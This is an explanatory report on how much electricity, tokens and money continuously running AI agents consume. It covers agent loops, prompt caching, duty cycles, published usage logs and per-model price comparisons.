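# Energy and compute demands of large populations of continuously running AI agents

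## What a continuously running agent is and what it consumes

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps working, or stays ready to work, for days or longer, calling a language model and software tools without a person prompting each step. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes such agents as running indefinitely and deciding how and when to act across many sessions. OpenAI announced persistent agents called Dots in September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot gets its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after the user closes the chat.

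Each step an agent takes uses electricity and paid time on specialised chips in a data centre. A single chatbot answer uses very little of either, but an agent that works through the day can use as much as thousands of such answers. Millions of agents could therefore place a noticeable demand on the world's chips and power stations. Estimating that demand starts with the steps one agent takes.

### The agent loop

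A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a program that calls the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

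The size of these prompts drives consumption. Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and the context is all the text a model takes into account in one call. The model retains nothing between calls, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains for its coding agent, so the program has to resend the full context each time.

Suppose an agent's context starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. By the hundredth call, the context holds 109,000 tokens, but the program has sent 5.95 million in total, because it sent the first 10,000 a hundred times, the next 1,000 ninety-nine times, and so on. Doubling the number of calls to 200 raises the total to 21.9 million, about 3.7 times as much.

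Every model has a maximum context, which limits this growth. When the conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version that preserves the gist, a step called compaction, and the context starts growing again. For an agent that runs for weeks, it is therefore reasonable to speak of a typical number of tokens per busy hour, though any particular hour may differ greatly.

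Three ways of using a model differ in how the loop runs. A chatbot answer usually takes one call and, without web searches or extended reasoning, around a thousand tokens, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use. A delegated task runs the loop until the job is finished; Hausfather's prompts to a coding agent averaged 12 model calls and 2.9 million tokens each. A persistent agent has no set end point; it pauses when it has nothing to do, and a timer or an outside event restarts the loop.

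OpenClaw, a free and open-source assistant first released in November 2025, is a well-known example. It runs on the owner's machine, communicates with the owner through messaging apps and typically sends its model calls to an outside provider. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes the scheduler that wakes the agent and lists possible triggers, including incoming Gmail messages and signals from other web services. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, a job can run at a fixed time, at regular intervals, when another program finishes or when a matching line appears in a log. The agent can also choose when to check next, within limits that the owner sets, and the owner can restrict a job to certain hours of the day.

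OpenClaw's explicit setup creates one such job, a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. If nothing needs attention, the check ends without a message, so the agent can run 48 times a day without the owner hearing from it.

A "continuously running" agent is always available but may be active only some of the time. Cloudflare, which sells hosting for agents, calls a long-running agent "an entity that exists continuously but runs intermittently". In its example, 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, so about 100 are running at any moment. The share of the day an agent spends calling a model is its duty cycle, here 1%. Estimates that treat every agent as busy around the clock would be 100 times too high in this case.

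### What happens inside a model call

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes in the compact format that Epoch AI assumes. Chips handle a call to such a model in two stages. In the first, prefill, they process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for each, which the model uses to refer back to that part of the text. In the second, decode, they write the output one token at a time, and for each new token they have to fetch the weights and the stored results from memory again.

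In Epoch AI's calculation, arithmetic speed limits prefill, when the model reads its input, while memory speed limits decode, when it writes its output. The two stages therefore strain different parts of the hardware and use different amounts of resources per token. Prices roughly reflect this difference, as Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for ordinary input.

The stored results are also what keeps the agent loop affordable. Most of each prompt is identical to the one before, so a provider that has kept the results can reuse them and run prefill only on the new text at the end. This gives three kinds of token to count:

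- fresh input, which the model processes for the first time
- cache reads, earlier text for which the provider reuses stored results
- output, which the model writes.

In the hundred-call example above, only 109,000 of the 5.95 million tokens sent are fresh input, and the other 98% can be cache reads. Real logs are similar. In Hausfather's, about 96% of all tokens were cache reads, and the model wrote 0.4%.

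Bolin writes that with caching, the resources needed to run the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. This is right about prefill but somewhat understates the total. During decode, the chips must still read the stored results for the entire context for every token they generate, so a long context uses substantial resources even when none of it is new. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cache reads at 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the price of ordinary input, depending on the model.

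A provider can reuse cached work only if the beginning of the prompt matches exactly, so a change near the start, such as a different set of tools, can force it to process everything after the change again. Caches also expire. Anthropic's last five minutes by default, and each use renews them. An agent in the middle of a task usually calls the model often enough to stay within that limit, but one that wakes every half hour does not. If that agent carries its history along, the entire history is billed as fresh input each time.

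Owners can pay for longer cache storage. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache that costs more to write to, and OpenClaw's *Prompt caching* suggests a check every 55 minutes to keep such a cache alive, while warning that every check still costs tokens. The same guide describes a 12-hour option for recent OpenAI models, with writing priced at 2.5 times the ordinary input rate. Two agents that do the same work in a day may therefore have quite different bills if one works in a single stretch and the other in short bursts.

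The other major saving is batching, in which chips fetch the weights from memory once and use them to write a token for every user in the batch. With 500 users, a single reading of Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes comes to one gigabyte per user. The stored results can't be shared this way, because they belong to each user's own conversation. They take up about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens on Epoch AI's figures. At 128,000 tokens, a length that Epoch AI uses to represent agents, the same proportion gives about 4.5 gigabytes, which is several times each user's share of the weights. Agents with long contexts therefore gain much less from batching than chatbot users do, which seems to be an important reason not to extrapolate from chatbots to agents by counting tokens alone. The exact numbers will differ for closed models, whose designs are mostly secret.

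### Power, energy and what a meter includes

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. A 100-watt device that runs for ten hours uses 1,000 watt-hours of energy, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh). Electricity bills use kilowatt-hours, but engineers rate power stations and grid connections in watts. Comparing agents' energy use with the power supply therefore requires converting it to average power, which is the energy used over a period divided by the length of the period. Skeptical Science puts Hausfather's average day of agent use at 3.0 kWh, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9. That is an average of 125 watts over 24 hours, although the actual demand came in bursts.

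Any figure for an agent's energy use depends on which parts of the system it includes. The narrowest figures cover only the accelerators, the chips that run the model. Wider ones add the rest of the server, machines that sit idle in case demand rises, cooling, or the energy used to manufacture the equipment. Published figures for the energy of a single query differ by orders of magnitude, and Hausfather attributes most of the disagreement to these choices.

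Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, power supply losses and other overheads. Multiplying an energy estimate by PUE adds these overheads, but if the estimate covers only the accelerators, the result still leaves out the rest of the server.

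An energy estimate may also leave out the machine that runs the agent's own program. Hausfather omits his laptop, which draws about 50 watts, as negligible beside the data centre's share. That is fair for a heavy user, but a laptop left on all day so that an agent can stand by would use 1.2 kWh. If the agent rarely calls a model, the laptop could easily use more energy than the data centre does for that agent. Cloudflare's system avoids most of this standby consumption by putting an agent into hibernation after about two idle minutes.

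### From one agent to a total

The whole estimate is a chain of multiplications:

total per day = agents × (24 hours × duty cycle) × tokens per busy hour × money or energy per token

An example agent uses 10 million tokens in eight busy hours, about 96% of them cache reads. The token count is roughly that of Hausfather's median session, and the cache-read share comes from the same logs, but the eight hours are an assumption. The agent therefore uses 1.25 million tokens per busy hour, or 30 million a day if it never idles. With a duty cycle of one third, it uses 10 million a day, as much as ten thousand simple chat exchanges. With Cloudflare's 1% duty cycle, it uses 300,000.

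The duty cycle and the tokens per busy hour are less independent than the formula implies. According to an older edition of OpenClaw's documentation, a routine check uses about 100,000 tokens if the agent carries its full conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts afresh. With a check every half hour, the agent would use 4.8 million tokens a day in the first case, as many as the example agent uses in nearly four busy hours, and at most 240,000 in the second. Both agents are idle for almost the whole day, so their duty cycles, measured in minutes, would hardly differ. For agents that mostly stand by, it is probably safer to multiply the number of wake-ups by the tokens each one uses.

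The last factor also combines three kinds of token with very different costs into one number. For money, the usual solution is a blended price, which is the total bill divided by the total number of tokens. This price is valid only for a similar mix of tokens. A blended price from an agent with 96% cache reads would badly understate the bill of an agent whose cache has expired by the time it wakes.

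A prospective owner can use the formula to decide whether the work is worth the daily bill and where to save, such as by waking the agent less often, shortening its context, or using a cheaper model for routine checks. The bill also determines who can run agents. For a while, subscribers to Anthropic's $20-a-month plan could run agents constantly at a flat price. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering outside tools such as OpenClaw in April 2026 and required their users to pay by consumption, saying it had not built the plans for that kind of use. In May, Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, reported that from 15 June Anthropic would split subscription billing into two pools, one for its own tools and one for third-party agents.

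Providers count all three kinds of token for every call because they bill for them, and a data centre's meter shows how much electricity the site draws. A regulator could not get the number of agents from either record. One account may run a single busy agent or hundreds that wake now and then, and a sleeping agent adds nothing to the provider's token count.

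## Counting the tokens one agent uses in a day

An agent's daily token count depends on how often it calls the model, how long its context is at each call and how much of the day it spends idle. A short formula covers the first two, and several sets of published logs provide values for it. Idle hours are harder to estimate, partly because an agent that does almost nothing all day can still use millions of tokens.

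### Why tokens grow faster than steps

Suppose an agent starts with a context of c tokens, which holds its instructions, its tool descriptions and the user's request. Each call adds a tokens, mostly tool results, and the program resends the whole context. The first call therefore reads c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a, and so on. Over k calls this adds up to

total input = kc + ak(k − 1)/2

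With c = 10,000, a = 2,000 and k = 100, the total is 10.9 million tokens. Only about 210,000 of these are new (the starting context plus 99 additions of 2,000 tokens). The model has already read the rest in earlier calls. After 11 calls, the second term is larger than the first, and from then on the number of calls matters much more than the length of the instructions.

These values are close to measurements from real use. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. When the context grew between calls, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The starting context is probably longer than 10,000 tokens. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) found almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code before he had typed anything.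 The two differences cancel out, since a start of 20,000 tokens and additions of 1,800 also give 10.9 million tokens for 100 calls.

Because of the squared term, an estimate of token use based on the average number of calls per task will be too low when tasks vary in length, and the error grows with the variation. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) reports that a coding agent took between 1 and 2,518 turns per benchmark task, with an average of 37. By the formula, two tasks of 37 calls each use 3.4 million tokens in total, while a task of 1 call and a task of 73 calls use 6.0 million, even though their average is also 37.

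Compaction limits how large an agent's context grows. Suppose an agent starts at 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per call and compacts back to 20,000 when it reaches about 200,000. Each cycle takes 90 calls and 9.8 million tokens, so 900 calls use 98 million. Without compaction, they would use 827 million. For an agent that runs for weeks, the formula reduces to the number of calls times the average context, here about 109,000 tokens. Compaction is rare in short sessions but matters for the total. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent and found compaction in only 7.8% of sessions, but it affected 44% of all tokens.

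Starting a new session has a similar effect. Two sessions of 50 calls use 5.9 million tokens, a little over half of what one session of 100 calls uses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the logs of an engineer who used Claude Code for ten weeks. The average call read 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last. Within a single task, the increase was only 1.4-fold, so most of the context came from earlier tasks. A new session for every task would have cut cache reads by 76%. That is an upper bound because the calculation leaves out the extra calls an agent would need to recover lost information.

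### Teams of agents

The same growth appears when agents read one another's work. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by teams of 2 to 30 agents. If every agent in a team of N reads a message from each of the others, the team reads N(N − 1) messages per round. At 500 tokens per message, 5 agents read 10,000 tokens per round and 30 agents read 435,000, more than forty times as many.

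If the agents also keep the whole discussion in their contexts, the two kinds of growth multiply. Over 20 rounds, the team of 5 would read about 2.4 million tokens and the team of 30 about 86 million.

Few teams need to work this way. When agents work independently, the total grows in proportion to their number, and when each reads only a few of the others, it falls in between. In coding tools, a main agent usually hands subtasks to subagents, each with its own short context, and gets back only the result. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study had 106 such delegations that ran to completion while the main agent waited. They averaged 12.6 calls and about 560,000 tokens each, and together used roughly 6% of all tokens.

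Prefix caching, the reuse of stored results described earlier, reduces how many tokens the chips must process again, though the team still reads the same number. According to Fortuna and colleagues, it can bring that processing back to linear growth if the calls run on the same host. If the agents are spread over several sites, each site may have to process the full shared text.

### What the logs record

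The most detailed personal record is still Hausfather's, published by Skeptical Science. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to just over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. That is 57 million tokens per calendar day and about 230,000 per call. His median session, including subagents, took a hundred-odd calls and around 10 million tokens, very close to what the formula gives for 100 calls.

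Hausfather works at a technology company and writes that he uses AI tools more than most people. On some days he ran several agents in parallel, so his daily total can include more than one agent's use. Use per session is a better basis for estimating what one agent uses.

The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' paper used 0.99 billion tokens in ten weeks, or 14 million a day. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens and output 0.36%, close to Hausfather's 96% and 0.4%. The record omits the engineer's smallest projects, those with fewer than about a million tokens, but this should affect the total very little.

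Couch's median session was much smaller, with 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. The instructions and tool descriptions alone, at almost 20,000 tokens per call, would account for about four fifths of that total. In a session this short, trimming the tool list probably saves more tokens than compacting the conversation. But Couch ran two or three agents at a time for several hours a day, so the daily total could still be large.

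All three records come from enthusiasts. Liu and colleagues' much broader data cover 3.2 million Copilot users in the United States and 761 million model calls in the first week of June 2026. The paper's description of the dataset lists 44.9 trillion prompt tokens for that week, which is 14 million per user, or 2 million a day. But its abstract gives 95 trillion tokens, or about 4 million per user a day. The lower total fits better with the 68,000 prompt tokens it reports for a typical call. The traces are a sample and may miss some sessions, but the average user, with about four recorded sessions in the week, clearly did much less than Hausfather.

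Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day, weekends included. Many employees presumably don't write software, so those who do may have used considerably more than this average. Some of the use may also have served no purpose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dashboard on which Meta employees competed to be the company's top token user, until it came down after press reports.

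Each average below is a recorded total divided by calendar days or by model calls, except Couch's, which is the total for his median session divided by that session's 24 calls.

| Record | Whose use | Tokens per person per day | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical Science | One climate scientist, 8 weeks | 57 million | 230,000 |
| Epoch AI | 85,000 Meta employees, 1 month | 24 million | not given |
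| Vartziotis and colleagues | One engineer, 10 weeks | 14 million | 267,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3.2 million Copilot users, 1 week | 2 million | 59,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, about 8 months | not given | 154,000 |
| Couch | One software developer | not given | 25,000 |

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 500 software problems, four times each, with no human help. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-answer reasoning problem. A controlled test like this can show how much the token count depends on the task, which logs of daily use can't do because they mix easy and hard work.

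When a model attempted the same problem several times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The additional tokens often didn't improve accuracy, which levelled off at moderate token use. In the high-token runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models were also poor at predicting their own token use and nearly always guessed too low, so an owner can't rely on an agent's estimate of how many tokens a job will take.

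These problems are isolated repairs, and most of the models date from 2025. Zhu and colleagues point out that such benchmarks leave out the context that builds up over a long session. The benchmarks are probably more useful for showing how much token use varies than for estimating a day's total.

Another way to estimate daily use is to calculate how many tokens replace a day of human work. The research firm SemiAnalysis described workflows in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did the work of financial analysts, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards and building company models. Eight hours' worth of this work cost roughly $7 to $30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at a blended price of about $1 per million. This range is based on spending rather than token counts, and it covers tasks that suit today's agents well.

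The time a task takes a person is also a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. In Bai and colleagues' test, 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. An agent may also produce a human workday's output in much less than eight hours.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software and data work that a person started and followed. None of it covers a persistent agent that watches an inbox for months. Such an agent might use far fewer tokens, because most messages need little attention, or far more, because nobody is there to stop it when it keeps repeating the same steps.

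### Errors in counting

Claude Code writes one log line for each block of content in a response, and every line repeats the token counts for the whole response. Adding up the lines would have multiplied Hausfather's total by 2.2. Separately, the AI tool that helped with his analysis counted two stored copies of every file, which doubled its first estimate. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. It is safer to compare the number of log lines with the number of distinct request identifiers and count each request once, as Couch did.

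Subagents, by contrast, lead to undercounting. The main session's log records only the last call of each delegated task, so Vartziotis and colleagues found 6.0 million tokens recorded there for work that had used 59.8 million. Nothing in that log indicates that tokens are missing, so the gap can be found only by adding up the subagents' own logs.

Counting only output tokens gives a total about 250 times too low for a mix like Hausfather's. Adding only the input and output fields is an easier mistake to make, because the field labelled "input" in Anthropic's records excludes cached text. For Vartziotis and colleagues' engineer, those two fields hold 0.38% of all tokens, or about 1,000 per call. A coding agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up far more than that, so an average this low shows that the cache reads are missing.

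Converting a total into output tokens carries the same risk. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token to estimate that Meta uses about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. In the personal logs above, the ratio is about 250 to 1 or higher, and at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median call had about 400 input tokens for each output token. If Meta's use resembled Hausfather's, the estimate would be nearer 100,000 output tokens per employee per day. The assumed ratio therefore affects any comparison with chip capacity measured in output tokens.

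Published usage logs come from heavy users, so they overstate typical use. Agarwal and colleagues used company records covering 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. Use at the 90th percentile was 71 times that at the 10th and 4.3 times the median. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the total.

In a distribution like this, the median describes a typical user, but the total is the number of users multiplied by the mean. One person's figure can be checked by scaling it up and comparing the result with a known total. If all 3.2 million Copilot users had matched Hausfather's daily average, the week's traffic would have been about 1,300 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times the 44.9 trillion in the dataset.

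### Waiting, waking and idling

Token totals for a session or a working day are measured over time that includes short waits for tools between calls. The "busy hours" used here, and the duty cycles based on them, therefore include those waits but not longer pauses.

An agent uses no tokens while it waits, but a pause can increase the computation its next call needs, because less of the input is cached. *TokTier* (2026) calculates this effect from developer logs that Zhu and colleagues released. When less than a minute had passed since the previous call, 96% of the input came from the cache. The share was 93% after one to five minutes, 70% after five to fifteen, 58% after fifteen minutes to an hour, and 17% after more than an hour. For a context of 120,000 tokens, the uncached input therefore rises from about 5,000 tokens after a pause of less than a minute to about 100,000 after more than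 an hour.

Most tool calls are too short for this to matter. In the *TraceLab* logs, only 4% took longer than a minute, though these made up 85% of the time spent on tools. Most cache misses came when the agent had finished and was waiting for a person to reply. Overall, cache misses made the chips process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text required. A persistent agent avoids these human pauses but has others, such as an hour-long test run or a reply that arrives the next day.

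An agent can also lose its cache without pausing. In Liu and colleagues' data, the cached share was only 8% just after a switch to another model. An owner who hands routine checks to a cheaper model should therefore give that model its own short context. Limited memory on the provider's hardware can also empty the cache. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, when the contexts of all the agents on a chip outgrew its memory, the system discarded stored results and had to recompute them.

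A low duty cycle is most misleading when an agent wakes on a timer. The half-hourly checks described earlier use 4.8 million tokens a day if each carries a 100,000-token history. With 58% of the input cached, about 2 million of those tokens are fresh. The example agent reads about 360,000 fresh tokens in eight busy hours. The standby agent therefore uses half as many tokens as the example agent but more than five times as much fresh input.

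An agent sitting idle overnight uses no tokens if no timer is running. When it resumes a 120,000-token conversation in the morning, its first call reads about 100,000 fresh tokens, which is 1% of a 10-million-token day but over a quarter of the day's fresh input. Half-hourly checks during 16 idle hours would add 3.2 million tokens if each one read the full history, or at most 160,000 if none did.

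Much of agents' idle time is currently due to people's habits. Daytime Copilot traffic peaks at four to five times its low point, and traffic falls substantially at night and on weekends. Agents that find their own work would flatten this pattern, and their duty cycle would then depend mainly on how much work there is and how much of it their owners will pay for.

### The example agent

The example agent uses 10 million tokens in an eight-hour shift, which matches Hausfather's median session and the formula's result for about 100 calls. This is toward the low end of the 7 to 30 million tokens from the analyst workflows and within the 2 to 57 million range of daily averages per person. With Hausfather's mix, the 10 million tokens consist of about 9.6 million cache reads, 360,000 tokens of fresh input and 40,000 of output. At an average context of 109,000 tokens, the agent makes roughly 90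 calls, or one every five minutes.

The example agent uses 30 million tokens a day, far fewer than it would if it worked without pause. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average turn, which runs from a user's prompt to the agent's final answer, used about 580,000 tokens in 396 seconds, or 5.3 million an hour. The averages in *TraceLab* imply about 19 million an hour while the agent is working on a request. At those rates, an agent that never paused would use about 130 million or 450 million tokens a day, 4 or 15 times as many as the example agent.

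The lower figure still seems the better starting point. The faster rates come from bursts of work that someone had prepared, and it isn't clear that many agents could find useful work at that pace all day. But the eight hours are the weakest assumption in the example, and "30 million a day if it never idles" describes an agent working nonstop at a pace set largely by people. If agents loop without a break, the results that follow are too low by a factor of at least four.

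| Pattern of use | Duty cycle | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Never idle | 100% | 30 million |
| One eight-hour shift | 33% | 10 million |
| The same shift, plus half-hourly checks with full history | slightly over 33% | 13.2 million |
| Mostly dormant | 1% | 300,000 |

The share of input tokens read from cache is also uncertain. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company whose coding agents sent 15.3 billion input tokens to Anthropic's Opus, about 480,000 per request, of which 99.3% were cache reads. When the company ran another model on its own servers, the share was 86.4%. Of the example agent's 10 million input tokens per shift, about 70,000 would be fresh at the first share and 1.4 million at the second.

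## Converting tokens into a daily bill

A provider's bill has three main parts, one for each kind of token. OpenAI's help pages describe multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate, then adding the results. The rates differ so widely that the headline price, usually the rate for fresh input, is a poor guide to what an agent costs.

Four current models cover a fair range of prices. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is from the Chinese company Moonshot.

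### From three rates to one blended price

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. Anthropic also charges $10 per million tokens, 1.25 times the input rate, to process text and store the results for five minutes. This higher rate applies to almost all of an agent's fresh input, because the agent resends nearly everything it reads.

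In one eight-hour shift, the example agent uses 9.6 million cache reads, 360,000 tokens of fresh input and 40,000 of output. On Fable 5.2, that costs:

- cache reads: 9.6 million × $0.20 per million = $1.92
- fresh input: 0.36 million × $10 per million = $3.60
- output: 0.04 million × $40 per million = $1.60

The total is $7.12 for 10 million tokens, a blended price of $0.71 per million. Pricing all 10 million at the $8 input rate would give $80, about eleven times too much. Fresh input makes up 3.6% of the tokens but half of the bill.

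A blended price can vary widely with the mix of tokens. Anthropic describes a one-hour session on Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model than Fable, with 10,000 tokens of fresh input, 40,000 cache reads and 15,000 tokens of output. The session's tokens cost about $0.35, or $5.35 per million. The example agent's tokens would cost $0.45 per million on the same model, a twelfth as much, mainly because output makes up 0.4% of them, compared with 23% in Anthropic's session.

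### The example agent on four models

In a blog post on the release, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), the developer Simon Willison lists Astra's rates as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Sol's as $2, $10 and $0.10. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from just before the 6.2 models, gives a charge of 1.25 times the input rate for storing text for 30 minutes. The calculation assumes that the newer models follow the same rule.

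Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same headline prices as Sol, but TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists cache reads at $0.20 and five-minute storage at $2. If Moonshot adds the storage charge to the ordinary input charge rather than replacing it, a shift costs $0.72 more than the table shows.

| Model | Blended price per million | One shift | One shift a day, per year | Never idle, per day | Never idle, per year |
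|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.71 | $7.12 | $2,600 | $21.36 | $7,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.90 | $9.04 | $3,300 | $27.12 | $9,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.23 | $2.26 | $820 | $6.78 | $2,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.30 | $3.04 | $1,100 | $9.12 | $3,300 |
| At $1 per million | $1.00 | $10.00 | $3,650 | $30.00 | $11,000 |

The price of cache reads can affect an agent's bill more than input and output prices do. Fable and Astra have identical input and output prices, yet the example agent costs 27% more to run on Astra. It costs 35% more on Kimi than on Sol. In both pairs, the model with the higher bill charges twice as much for cache reads. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut input and output prices by 20% and the cache-read price by 60%, from $1 to $0.40. The example agent's bill fell by 44%, from $16.10 to $9.04 a shift.

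The last row uses the blended price of roughly $1 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis found for work on Opus 4.7. All four current models cost less. Several older Claude models still cost $5 per million tokens for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cache reads. At those rates, the example agent's tokens would cost $0.81 per million, or $1 if 93% of its input came from the cache instead of 96%. The SemiAnalysis figure looks slightly high for today's flagships, but it is a convenient round number and leaves some room for costs outside the model.

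### When the cache misses

On Fable 5.2, a cache read costs a fiftieth as much as fresh input that the provider stores. Each percentage point of input that moves from cached to fresh adds about $1 to the cost of a shift, or 14% of the bill. The table's cache shares come from the logs described earlier. The 99.3% and 86.4% are from one company's coding agents, and the 70% is from developers' calls after pauses of five to fifteen minutes.

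| Input read from cache | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | $4.28 | $6.25 | $1.56 | $2.52 |
| 96.4% (example agent) | $7.12 | $9.04 | $2.26 | $3.04 |
| 86.4% | $16.87 | $18.59 | $4.65 | $4.83 |
| 70% | $32.87 | $34.27 | $8.57 | $7.77 |

Kimi's discount for cached text is smaller than Sol's, so a cache miss adds less to its bill. Kimi is cheaper than Sol when the cache share is below about 83%. An owner who compares the models at only one cache share may therefore pick the more expensive one for an agent whose frequent pauses lower its cache share.

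The example agent makes about one call every five minutes, so evenly spaced calls would keep running into the five-minute limit on Anthropic's default cache. The logs behind the agent's 96% share come from people whose calls arrived in bursts. A steadier agent would need Anthropic's one-hour cache, which costs $16 per million tokens to write on Fable and raises the bill for a shift to $9.28, slightly more than Astra with its 30-minute cache. But reprocessing a 109,000-token context costs about $1.07 more than reading it from the cache, so the one-hour cache is cheaper if a shift has at least three pauses longer than five minutes.

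The difference is largest for the standby agent described earlier, whose half-hourly checks each include a 100,000-token history. If the cache has expired before each check, a day of checks costs at least $38 on Fable, more than five times as much as a full shift of work. With the one-hour cache, they cost about $2.50 a day. With a fresh 5,000-token context on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, they cost about two cents a day.

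### Cheaper models, batches and speed

Many of an agent's steps are routine, such as extracting a date from an email, and a small model can often handle them. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as suited to common tasks that need less intelligence and gives its price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Running the example agent on Luna for a full shift would cost about $0.16.

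Moving half of the work from Astra to Luna cuts the bill from $9.04 to $4.60, while moving it to Sol cuts the bill to $5.65. The half that stays with Astra costs $4.52 either way, so finding more steps that don't need Astra would usually save more than finding an even cheaper model for the steps already moved.

These figures assume that each model keeps its own cached context. If the agent passes a 109,000-token conversation from Astra to Sol and back, and neither has it cached, the round trip adds about $1.31. Three such round trips would cost more than the $3.39 saved by moving half of the work to Sol. Giving the small model a short, self-contained job is cheaper. Short jobs also avoid Haiku 5.5's fivefold price increase for prompts over 100,000 tokens, a limit that includes cached text.

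Anthropic takes 50% off input and output for batched work, which it processes asynchronously, and its September 2026 rate card shows the same reduction for cache reads. A fully batched shift on Fable would cost $3.56. However, an agent can't batch its own loop, because it needs each answer before it can decide on the next call. Anthropic's hosted service for agents, Claude Managed Agents, has no batch discount for this reason. An agent could still batch separate tasks, such as classifying a thousand saved emails overnight. If a quarter of its bill qualified for the discount, it would save an eighth of the total, or $0.89 a shift.

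Faster output costs more. Fable's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly and doubles every rate, so a shift costs $14.24. Moonshot's Highspeed version of Kimi is two to three times faster at twice the price, but Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that cache hits cost the same as in the standard version. If the charge for storing text also doubles, the example agent's bill rises by only 37%, from $3.04 to $4.16. OpenAI's four price tiers for GPT-6 Astra range from half to six times the standard rate, so two owners could pay very different prices for the same tokens.

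### Tool calls, sandboxes and storage

An agent that runs code usually does so in a sandbox, an isolated computer that keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for a Managed Agents session, but only while it is running. That adds $0.64 to an eight-hour shift, and about $700 a year for an agent that never idles.

OpenAI rents out sandboxes, the computers that agents work on, at prices based on memory size. One with 4 gigabytes costs $0.12 per 20 minutes, or $2.88 for eight hours, which is more than the $2.26 cost of the example agent's tokens on Sol. The largest, with 64 gigabytes, costs $138 a day if it runs continuously. As tokens get cheaper, the sandbox may become the larger part of the bill, particularly for owners who leave it running between tasks.

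Web searches cost $10 per thousand at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Kimi's *API pricing* lists them at $4 per thousand. If the example agent searched once with each of its 90 calls, the searches would cost $0.90 a shift at the higher price. The provider also bills the search results as input tokens.

Anthropic doesn't charge a fee for fetching a web page, but it does charge for the tokens in the text. It estimates that an average page uses about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000. On Fable, reading that paper costs $1.25 the first time and 2.5 cents on each later call while it stays in context. Forty later calls add another dollar, though the agent may have needed the paper only once.

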